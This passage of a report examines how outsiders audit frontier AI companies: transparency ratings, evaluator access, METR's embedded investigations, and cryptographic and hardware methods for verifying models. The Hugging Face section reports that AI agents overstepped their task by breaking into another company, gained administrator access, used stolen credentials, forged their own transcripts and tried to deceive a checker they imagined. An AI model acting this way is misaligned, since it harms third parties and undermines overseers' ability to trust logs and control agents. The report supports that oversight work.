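| Outside access to the raw chain of thought | 5 | 5 | Partial, in a joint indicator with architecture |
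| Architecture specifications | 4 | 3 | Partial, in a joint indicator with chain-of-thought access |
| How much reading the chain of thought improves monitoring | 5 | 2 | Full |
| Training pressure on the chain of thought | 5 | 1 | Not among the five indicators |

Outsiders can hardly check the only indicator that all three companies report in full, because reproducing the figure would require the raw chains of thought, which the companies share only in part. Training pressure, the problem in Google's accident, is as informative as any indicator on the list but is rated lowest for verifiability.

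An outsider with suitable access could check a description of a system's architecture against the code, but companies regard the details as valuable secrets. Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic as saying that it would "generally seek" to share architecture information with evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that this information carries a high risk of accidental leaks.

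These ratings are rough because one researcher assigned them, another reviewed them, and the scale defines only its two ends. Davies and Bearman also argue that full reporting is feasible because at least one company has reported each indicator. But on four of the five indicators, all three companies reported only partially, which weakens their argument.

### What access evaluators got

Companies also describe in their documents what access they gave outside testers. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compiled a record of this access for eight companies from published reports and the companies' survey answers.

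| Company and model | Closest access on record | Longest continuous access | Who could publish the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early versions, through an API | Not stated | Evaluators, after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | A version without safety training or filters, through an API | Two to three weeks | Evaluators, after company review for tests before release |
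| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Queries with safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Company staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | A version without safety training or filters, through an API | More than five weeks | Evaluators, after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A version without safety training or filters, through an API | Not stated | Evaluators, without approval, after release |

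The EU's Code of Practice describes much closer access. Evaluators should get relevant training data, enough time, and access to such things as activations, gradients, token probabilities and chains of thought. The Code makes exceptions for models that are demonstrably as safe as an existing one and for companies that can't find a suitable evaluator. The record mentions no evaluator who received activations or gradients. But the record dates from before the AI Office could enforce the rules, so it doesn't show whether companies meet the Code's terms now.

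Some entries are also hard to confirm. Google DeepMind and xAI didn't name their evaluators, so nobody could ask them whether their access was adequate. OpenAI named nine organisations but had the final say over what its system card included from their work. METR, however, published its own full report.

The record lists no external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. But anyone can download the weights of Llama 4 and R1, the Meta and DeepSeek models it covers, and run white-box tests on them. In the transparency index, a developer gets one point for releasing weights, the same as for publishing an organisation chart. An outsider could check far more about R1 than about GPT-5, even though OpenAI's entry on external testing is the longest in the record.

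## What auditors working inside AI companies have found

Until late 2025, outside evaluators mostly tested models by sending queries through an API. During 2026, a few worked in company offices, read internal documents and raw transcripts, and questioned staff. Most of them came from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of the most capable models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a first pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR later assessed one company at a time.

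### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated, spending six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

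OpenAI set the period the auditors could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. None of the questions concerned the models' architecture.

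The investigators could not query the main model, a research prototype. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model after the attack and that its own researchers could not use it either. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could request data. They received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and a copy of the agents' messages to one another, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

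The agents were supposed to work alone. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the tasks are, by accident, impossible to solve in the intended way. An agent stuck on one of these tasks noticed that it could create folders in a shared store of software packages, and that other agents could read the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help. About 1,200 agents went on to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

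Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret codes that prove a task is complete. They held the codes back because they believed a checker would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI was not running such a checker, so the agents could have cheated successfully right away, but they spent days looking for ways to deceive the one they imagined. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and their chains of thought show they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

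About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research prototype, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* confirms that the company never intended to release the prototype. An auditor who tested every model OpenAI sold would therefore have missed the one mainly responsible for the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the incident in arguing against testing only finished models, and adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

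OpenAI's handling of an earlier problem is a good example of such a procedure. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to the package store, where agents were already leaving each other messages. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the store with a fresh copy on 6 July, and approved a restart the next day. The replacement erased the old messages but still allowed agents to communicate, and they were sending messages through the new store less than a day after the new runs began.

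No architecture description would cover any of this. A model with the same weights would have had far less opportunity to coordinate an attack if the package store had isolated its users from one another.

### How well the investigators could check their evidence

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way would exaggerate how many agents took part. After the investigators questioned the selection, OpenAI provided an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

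To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured a little over 90% because many had gaps. This method is useful for any auditor who depends on a company's choice of records. If an auditor can trace all of 100 random messages, the untraceable share is probably below 3%, because a larger share would put at least one untraceable message in the sample more than 95% of the time.

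The method works only if the list of messages is intact. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in a way that mattered, but could not rule it out.

Agents had also tampered with at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, by making the log show a different command from the one they ran. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but a better forgery might leave no trace. Auditors who ask for training records or logs usually worry that the company might have edited them, but in this case they also had to consider whether the models had done so.

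The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, reviewing the case, suggested that the first had overstated the problem because the other attacking agents had approved the change. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying in its analysis but doubts that it would have detected such lying.

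OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 quotations from chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the prototype. According to METR, no other redaction was important to the conclusions.

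METR also disclosed a subtler influence. It relies on good relations with companies and doesn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators, and it acknowledges that this affected its judgment calls in drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission is unusually frank, but readers can't tell which passages would have been different.

On LessWrong, where the report was posted as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a commenter blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates plane crashes. OpenAI was under little legal pressure to offer more access. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, whose narrow definition of a critical incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk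 from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work at Anthropic was about the company's general case for safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: misaligned models, AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post that explains the report's argument.

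The argument about misalignment has several layers. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds. In a simplified form:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(capable) × *P*(misaligned, if capable) × *P*(safeguards fail, if both)

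Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of it and had no access to the company's tools or systems. They describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree, as a best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

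A safety argument that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of being capable enough, a 20% chance of being misaligned if so, and a 50% chance of then getting past the safeguards. The risk is 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk is 5%. METR's agreement about the July models is therefore little help in judging their successors.

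The internal version also led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

Redactions made for security can bias the evidence in a company's favour, even if the company doesn't intend to mislead. Suppose an internal report describes ten incidents, of which the company's monitors caught eight. The company may have a good reason to withhold the two failures, since they show how to evade the monitors, but the public then sees eight successes out of eight. Only someone who has read both versions can tell how much the redactions bias the evidence.

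Monitoring coverage also depends on the company rather than the model. An appendix to Anthropic's report describes how the company monitors internal use, including automated checks of past activity, reviews of code changes, and software that blocks some actions. If two companies ran identical models but only one monitored all of its agents, the other would face more risk.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

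METR also spent much longer at Anthropic assessing whether AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the terms. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark results, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR again took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

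METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

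These figures bear on a claim in the risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

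The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it hid how close the estimate was to 2. That matters when a company uses such figures to judge whether it needs stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

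An auditor can't calculate from a model's architecture, or even its weights, how much a company's staff use AI or how much it speeds up their work. That takes the company's usage data and people who can explain it. The public has to take more of this assessment on trust than of the earlier review, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

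In October Anthropic made closer access for independent evaluators a standing arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help attackers, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report reasoned conclusions. Anthropic has started to give a team from METR "employee-like" access. Evaluators with this kind of access are called embedded assessors.

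春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems to nearly the same extent as its own risk team. Anthropic also gave them company computers and desks. Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their findings. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and weaker rights to publish.

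On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Subject | Material it may use | Notable restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team | Anthropic can require some redactions |
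| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, flagged behaviour | Limits on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during training | Checkpoints, attempts at tasks and monitoring records | One training run, though OpenAI's largest of its kind |
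| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and past transcripts | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internals | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's pilot involves six people for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. The pilots are too recent to have produced substantial findings, but their terms already show what the assessors will be able to report.

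The restriction on Transluce is serious because an internal-only model was the main cause of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it couldn't tell the public. It could, however, tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

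Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the monitors don't cover some group of agents. Apollo would have to find evidence of the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that OpenAI refused and how that limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

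### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged that independent evaluators would get employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and calls all four organisations good choices, but argues the terms fall well short of the pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord on AI. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but because OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge, he suspects it is retreating from that pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

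Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would deter employees who want to report something the company is hiding.

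OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

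The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce, one of OpenAI's chosen assessors, describes its own access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. The pilots can still be useful. METR's access to checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records from a very large training run would put it in a good position to catch a fault such as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning. Narrow access works when the fault lies within the agreed scope, but the scope may omit the right subject because nobody thought to include it. Informal conversations with staff are one of the best ways to discover such omissions.

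### What remained unverified

The agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation left out several of the most important questions: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's response was adequate. The investigators also could not establish whether other models had been trained on the prototype's output, which matters because some traits pass between models through seemingly unrelated data.

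The period ended before some of the most serious events. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents eventually gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Another internal model, from the same family as Astra, found a signing key that earlier agents had left and used it to create a new administrator credential. The investigators' report gave outsiders no independent account of either event, and OpenAI released Astra eight days after its publication.

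Even within the agreed period, the investigators relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical to the attack had happened between 26 June and the replacement of the package store. They saw only one transcript from before the replacement. They never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

Other researchers can't easily repeat the work because OpenAI has withdrawn the prototype. Even the original investigators could not rerun some of their early experiments on the full set of transcripts. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, responded to Anthropic's announcement by saying that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

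Companies' control over what the auditors published also differed from case to case.

| METR's assessment | Company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Could redact non-public information | Some quotations and figures, and context about the prototype |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's report | Could veto publication or redact anything | Nothing |
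| Acceleration of Anthropic's research | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from the review it had the most power over and a great deal from the one based on the closest access, probably because the second contained far more secrets. The amount of redaction is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness. It is more useful to know whether the missing evidence affected the conclusions, and METR had the right to disclose this in the assessment of Anthropic's research. Readers then learn that a finding depends on hidden evidence, though they still can't judge that evidence themselves.

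Selection bias is harder to correct for. These auditors went where companies invited them, and the one incident they investigated was too large to conceal. A company that expected a damaging verdict could have chosen not to invite anyone. The cases prove that particular failures happened, such as agents forging their own logs, but they can't show how common such failures are at these companies or at companies that admitted no auditors. Even a cooperative company can overlook the relevant records, as Anthropic did in its first search for break-ins.

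## Checking claims without handing over the model

An auditor who has carefully tested a model still needs to know that the company's customers get the same model. Dickson raised this problem for formal proofs, and readers of a published architecture face it too. Cryptography and trusted hardware can partly solve it while keeping the company's weights secret.

### X's published feed code

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that chooses posts for its "For You" feed, but outsiders still can't tell what code the feed is running.

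| Release | What it included | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Much of the recommendation code, and the points that each kind of interaction earned | Model weights, training data, code for recommending ads |
| January 2026 | Code for a new system built around a transformer | The trained model, its training data, the points |
| 15 May 2026 | A ranking program that anyone can run, with a "mini" trained model, and code for placing ads | Apparently the full-size model |
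| 13 August 2026 | Code that affects how visible a post is, and a tool that shows users any labels limiting their reach | Apparently still the live model's weights |

Twitter said in 2023 that it was withholding the training data and model weights to protect users' safety and privacy, but readers could see how many points its algorithm gave to replies and retweets. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered counted as much as 75, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). But platforms often change such values, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out, and Twitter had already updated the file that listed them once by the time the institute wrote about it.

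In the current system, a transformer predicts how likely a reader is to like, share or report each post. X (2026) gives the formula that turns these predictions into a ranking:

Score = sum over all actions of (points for the action × predicted probability of the action)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post has a 10% chance of getting a like and a 1% chance of getting reported. If a like adds 1 point and a report subtracts 5, the post scores 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. If a report subtracts 50 points, the post scores −0.4 and probably never appears. Someone who read the January code knew the formula but not the points or the probabilities. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it depends on.

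The switch to a transformer also made the code less revealing. Wiedemann's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* reports that earlier versions openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts. In a transformer, any such preference would be in the weights, so people couldn't find it by reading the code.

The May release included a tiny model with two layers and four attention heads. A researcher can run it and get a ranking, but won't learn whether X's servers would produce the same one. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that X said in August it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair". *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to that release, lists the live model's weights among the missing pieces.

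Publishing the live weights would not be enough either, because outsiders couldn't tell from the file whether those weights were the ones running. X could publish one set and use another, or publish the right set and replace it the next day. The feed also depends on filters, points and user data that are not in the model. X also has a legitimate reason to keep the live weights secret, because spammers and fraudsters could use them to work out how to get their posts promoted.

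In July, Musk promised to publish all of X's code and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). That check matters most, and no results seem to have appeared.

### Fixing a model without revealing it

A cryptographic commitment lets a company fix its choice of model now and show later that it has not switched. The company feeds the model's files into a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code:

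*c* = *H*(*r*, architecture, *θ*, settings)

Here *H* is the hash function, *θ* is the list of weights, and *r* is a long random number that stops outsiders from testing guesses about the contents. With SHA-256, *c* is 32 bytes long, even for the 60.8-gibibyte file of gpt-oss-120b. If the company changes a single weight, it gets an unrelated *c*, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of files with the same *c*. When the company reveals the files and *r*, to the public or to a court, anyone who receives them can recompute *c* and compare.

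An outsider has to trust only the hash function and whoever recorded the date, but learns very little. A company could commit to a file of random numbers, or to a safe model that it never runs. It could also commit to a hundred models and mention only the one that did best in testing, though a public register of commitments would at least show how many it had made. The commitment also has to cover the model's settings, because they affect its behaviour.

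### Proving what the model computed

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The company would prove this statement about a test question *x* and an answer *y*:

The company knows *r* and *θ* such that *H*(*r*, architecture, *θ*, settings) = *c* and *f*(*x*; *θ*) = *y*

Here an outsider does need an architecture description. It supplies *f*, the calculation that the proof is about, and without *f* the outsider ordinarily couldn't check the proof.

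Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the company says that the product of tables *A* and *B* is *C*. The checker picks a list of random numbers, *v*, and tests whether *A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two sides almost certainly differ. For square tables with 2,880 rows, the width of gpt-oss-120b, multiplying *A* by *B* in the ordinary way takes about 24 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 25 million. Many zero-knowledge systems combine checks like this with commitments, so that the checker never sees the tables.

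The proof hides the weights, but the proven outputs can still reveal them. For example, the one-unit filter calculates *w*·*d* + *b*. If its owner proves that the output is 1 when *d* = 1 and −1 when *d* = 0, anyone can work out that *b* is −1 and *w* is 2. If the owner proves only that the filter refused the first request and accepted the second, many values of *w* and *b* remain possible. So the parties have to decide how much of each output to reveal, whichever proof system they use.

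An outsider has to trust the mathematics, the program that checks the proof, and the translation of the model into a form that proof systems can use. These systems work with whole numbers, so developers usually round the model's values first, and the rounded model may occasionally give a different answer from the model customers use.

The main obstacle is the computing time a company needs to generate these proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a May meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held for more than 100 researchers and engineers. According to the report, generating the proofs has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model. It gives no timings, but if a proof took 10,000 times as long as the answer, a five-second answer would need about 14 hours, and a test with 500 such answers would need about 290 days on one machine. Bing-Jyue Chen's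 group at the University of Illinois and others have narrowed the gap over the past two years, and the report describes real-time proofs for the largest models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### Trusting a chip or repeating the calculation

Attestation relies on hardware instead of mathematics. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. When the chip loads a program, it hashes the program and signs a statement containing the hash. The program can hash the weights and the test questions, run the model, and add the score to the statement. An outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with the earlier commitments. Someone also has to read the program to check that what it does is sensible, since the signature only identifies it.

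This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the model does its ordinary calculation, but the outsider has to trust more people, including the chip's designer, its manufacturer, and whoever manages the keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that such chips usually offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access, so they also need enclosures that block or at least record tampering.

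Size is another difficulty. According to the report, current systems are generally unsuitable for large-scale use with the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each would fill 2 terabytes, or 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. The attestation would have to cover all those chips and the connections between them.

An outsider who distrusts the chip could ask for the model's outputs to be checked on another machine. The company logs its model's inputs and outputs, and someone reruns a random sample to see whether the committed model gives the same answers. The rerun requires the weights, so it has to happen somewhere that both sides consider secure. The log also has to be complete, which can't be safely assumed after OpenAI's agents altered their own transcripts.

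Even an honest rerun may not match, because computers round numbers as they go. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Graphics chips can add the same numbers in different orders on different runs, and a tiny difference can change the next token, after which the two texts diverge. In mixture-of-experts models, the routing of tokens to experts can also vary. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that overcomes these difficulties.

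### Checking the training records

A company may also claim that it trained the model on certain data with certain rewards, and an auditor can test this by repeating parts of the training. The company commits to a series of checkpoints and to the data, code and random numbers it used between them. The auditor picks some segments at random, reruns each from its starting checkpoint using the recorded steps, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The last checkpoint also has to match the commitment for the released model, or the company could have continued training in secret.

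If the company falsified a share *s* of the segments and the auditor repeats *m* of them, then:

Chance of catching at least one false segment ≈ 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

If 50 of 1,000 training segments are false, an auditor who repeats 60 at random has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 6%. That is worrying because a short stretch of training can do a lot of damage, as Schreiber and Goldstein's 40-step runs did. An auditor would do better to repeat all of the final stages and sample only from pre-training, where one segment matters less.

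Even an honest rerun will differ slightly from the original because of rounding, so the auditor must allow some tolerance, and a dishonest company could try to hide a small change within it. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model's attempts depend on chance and on outside software, such as websites or programming tools, that may have changed since. A match also shows only what the company did. An auditor who repeated Google's run with the accidental penalty would get the same weights, and would notice the fault only by reading the reward code.

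Workshop participants treated evidence about training mainly as a direction for future research. Groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed using zero-knowledge proofs for a narrower claim about how much computation training used.

### Comparing a public service with a reference model

The cheapest check needs no help from the company. If an outsider has a reference copy of the model, as anyone can for gpt-oss, the outsider can send the same prompts to a public service and to the copy and compare the answers. Suppose the copy answers "yes" to some question with a probability of 60%, and the service says "yes" in 200 of 400 attempts, or 50%. The standard error is:

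√(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 0.0245

The gap of ten percentage points is therefore about four standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 such tests. The service is almost certainly running a different model, or the same model with different settings. The test can't show which, and the cause may be innocent, such as storing the weights with fewer bits to save money.

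A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If someone has altered the model to misbehave on one prompt in a million, a test of 1,000 random prompts has a 0.1% chance of triggering the misbehaviour. A dishonest provider could also recognise the tester's account and send those queries to the genuine model. Closed models usually have no reference copy to test against, although a regulator could save a large set of answers from the version it tested and compare later answers with those.

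### One audit from start to finish

These methods work best in combination. Suppose a company wants to show that its model refuses requests for help with hacking, but will not share the weights, and the auditor will not share the test in case the company trains on it. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, described approaches to this kind of two-sided secrecy at the workshop. An audit could run as follows:

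1. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, architecture and settings.
2. The auditor publishes a commitment to 500 requests and to the program that will score the replies. Because the model is already fixed, the company can't train on the requests, and because the test is fixed too, the auditor can't drop requests after seeing the replies.
3. Each side encrypts its own files and sends them to a machine with attestation. Before releasing its decryption key, each checks the machine's signed statement to make sure that the agreed program, and nothing else, is running.
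4. The machine hashes the files and stops if they don't match the commitments. Otherwise it runs the model on the 500 requests, scores the replies, and erases everything except the total.
5. It signs a short statement with the code for the model, the code for the test, and the result, say 490 refusals out of 500. The auditor publishes the statement, and anyone can check the signature.
6. After the release, the company's servers attach a similar signed statement to their replies. Users, or software acting for them, check that it names the model in the published result.

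Without the last step, the score applies to a file that the company may never use. X's releases lack this step. *AViD Workshop 2026* singles out proving which version of a model is running as both feasible with current methods and commercially useful, because a company could also use it to detect tampering by an employee or intruder. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights.

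A zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted machine in this audit, but it has a drawback besides the computation it requires. The company would have to run the model and generate the proof itself. It would therefore see the 500 requests, so the auditor would need a new test next time.

### A design for rivals who trust nothing

Governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty can't assume that the chipmaker is honest, though commercial auditors usually can. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sketches a system for governments in this position. Cankaya wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. The system might enforce rules such as a ban on developing leading models that reason in unreadable activations, or requirements that companies commit to every checkpoint and run only approved models,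 including internally.

The design separates recording from checking. Simple devices on the data centre's network cables copy the traffic and hash it, and the inspecting side receives only the signed hashes. It later picks some of these hashes at random, and the data centre's owner must feed the matching records into a sealed, disconnected set of machines, which rerun the work and release an answer in an agreed format. Confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. Neither side has to trust a digital chip that the other made, because each runs the critical calculations on its own hardware and they compare results.

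Random checks can be sparse because the cheater wants to stay hidden. Cankaya borrows a condition from earlier work on cryptography, under which cheating doesn't pay if:

Chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

If inspectors check 1% of all jobs, they miss a single forbidden job 99% of the time, but the chance that they miss all of 500 forbidden jobs is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. If the penalty for getting caught is ten times the gain from cheating, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter it, and a cheater reaches that chance with the eleventh forbidden job. These checks should work well against a secret training run, which takes many jobs. They work much less well against someone who needs only one dangerous answer from an approved model, and Cankaya considers misuse of approved models the hardest violation to detect.

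The draft aims for a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and that inspectors could install within weeks or months. These are targets, not measurements, and several engineering problems remain:

- Nobody can yet show that an advanced chip from someone else's factory is free of hidden changes, which is why the design relies on duplicate hardware, guards and inspections.
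- An attacker can build a replica of the system and practise on it in secret.
- A mismatch doesn't reveal its own cause, which could be cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of jobs a day. If one innocent job in a million failed the comparison, they would have to investigate several false alarms daily, and a real cheater could blame the same fault.

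Researchers at the workshop were working on partial answers. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp measured the power use of AI chips to classify the kind of work they were doing. These measurements are too coarse to reveal many secrets, and they don't rely on the chips' own reports. Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND outlined a scheme in which a machine is challenged to prove what its memory holds, or that the memory has been erased. If unused memory has to hold data chosen by the inspectors, there is less room for a hidden model. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that useful assurance will probably need several such methods together, and that many are not ready for large-scale use.

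### The gap between a proved score and safety

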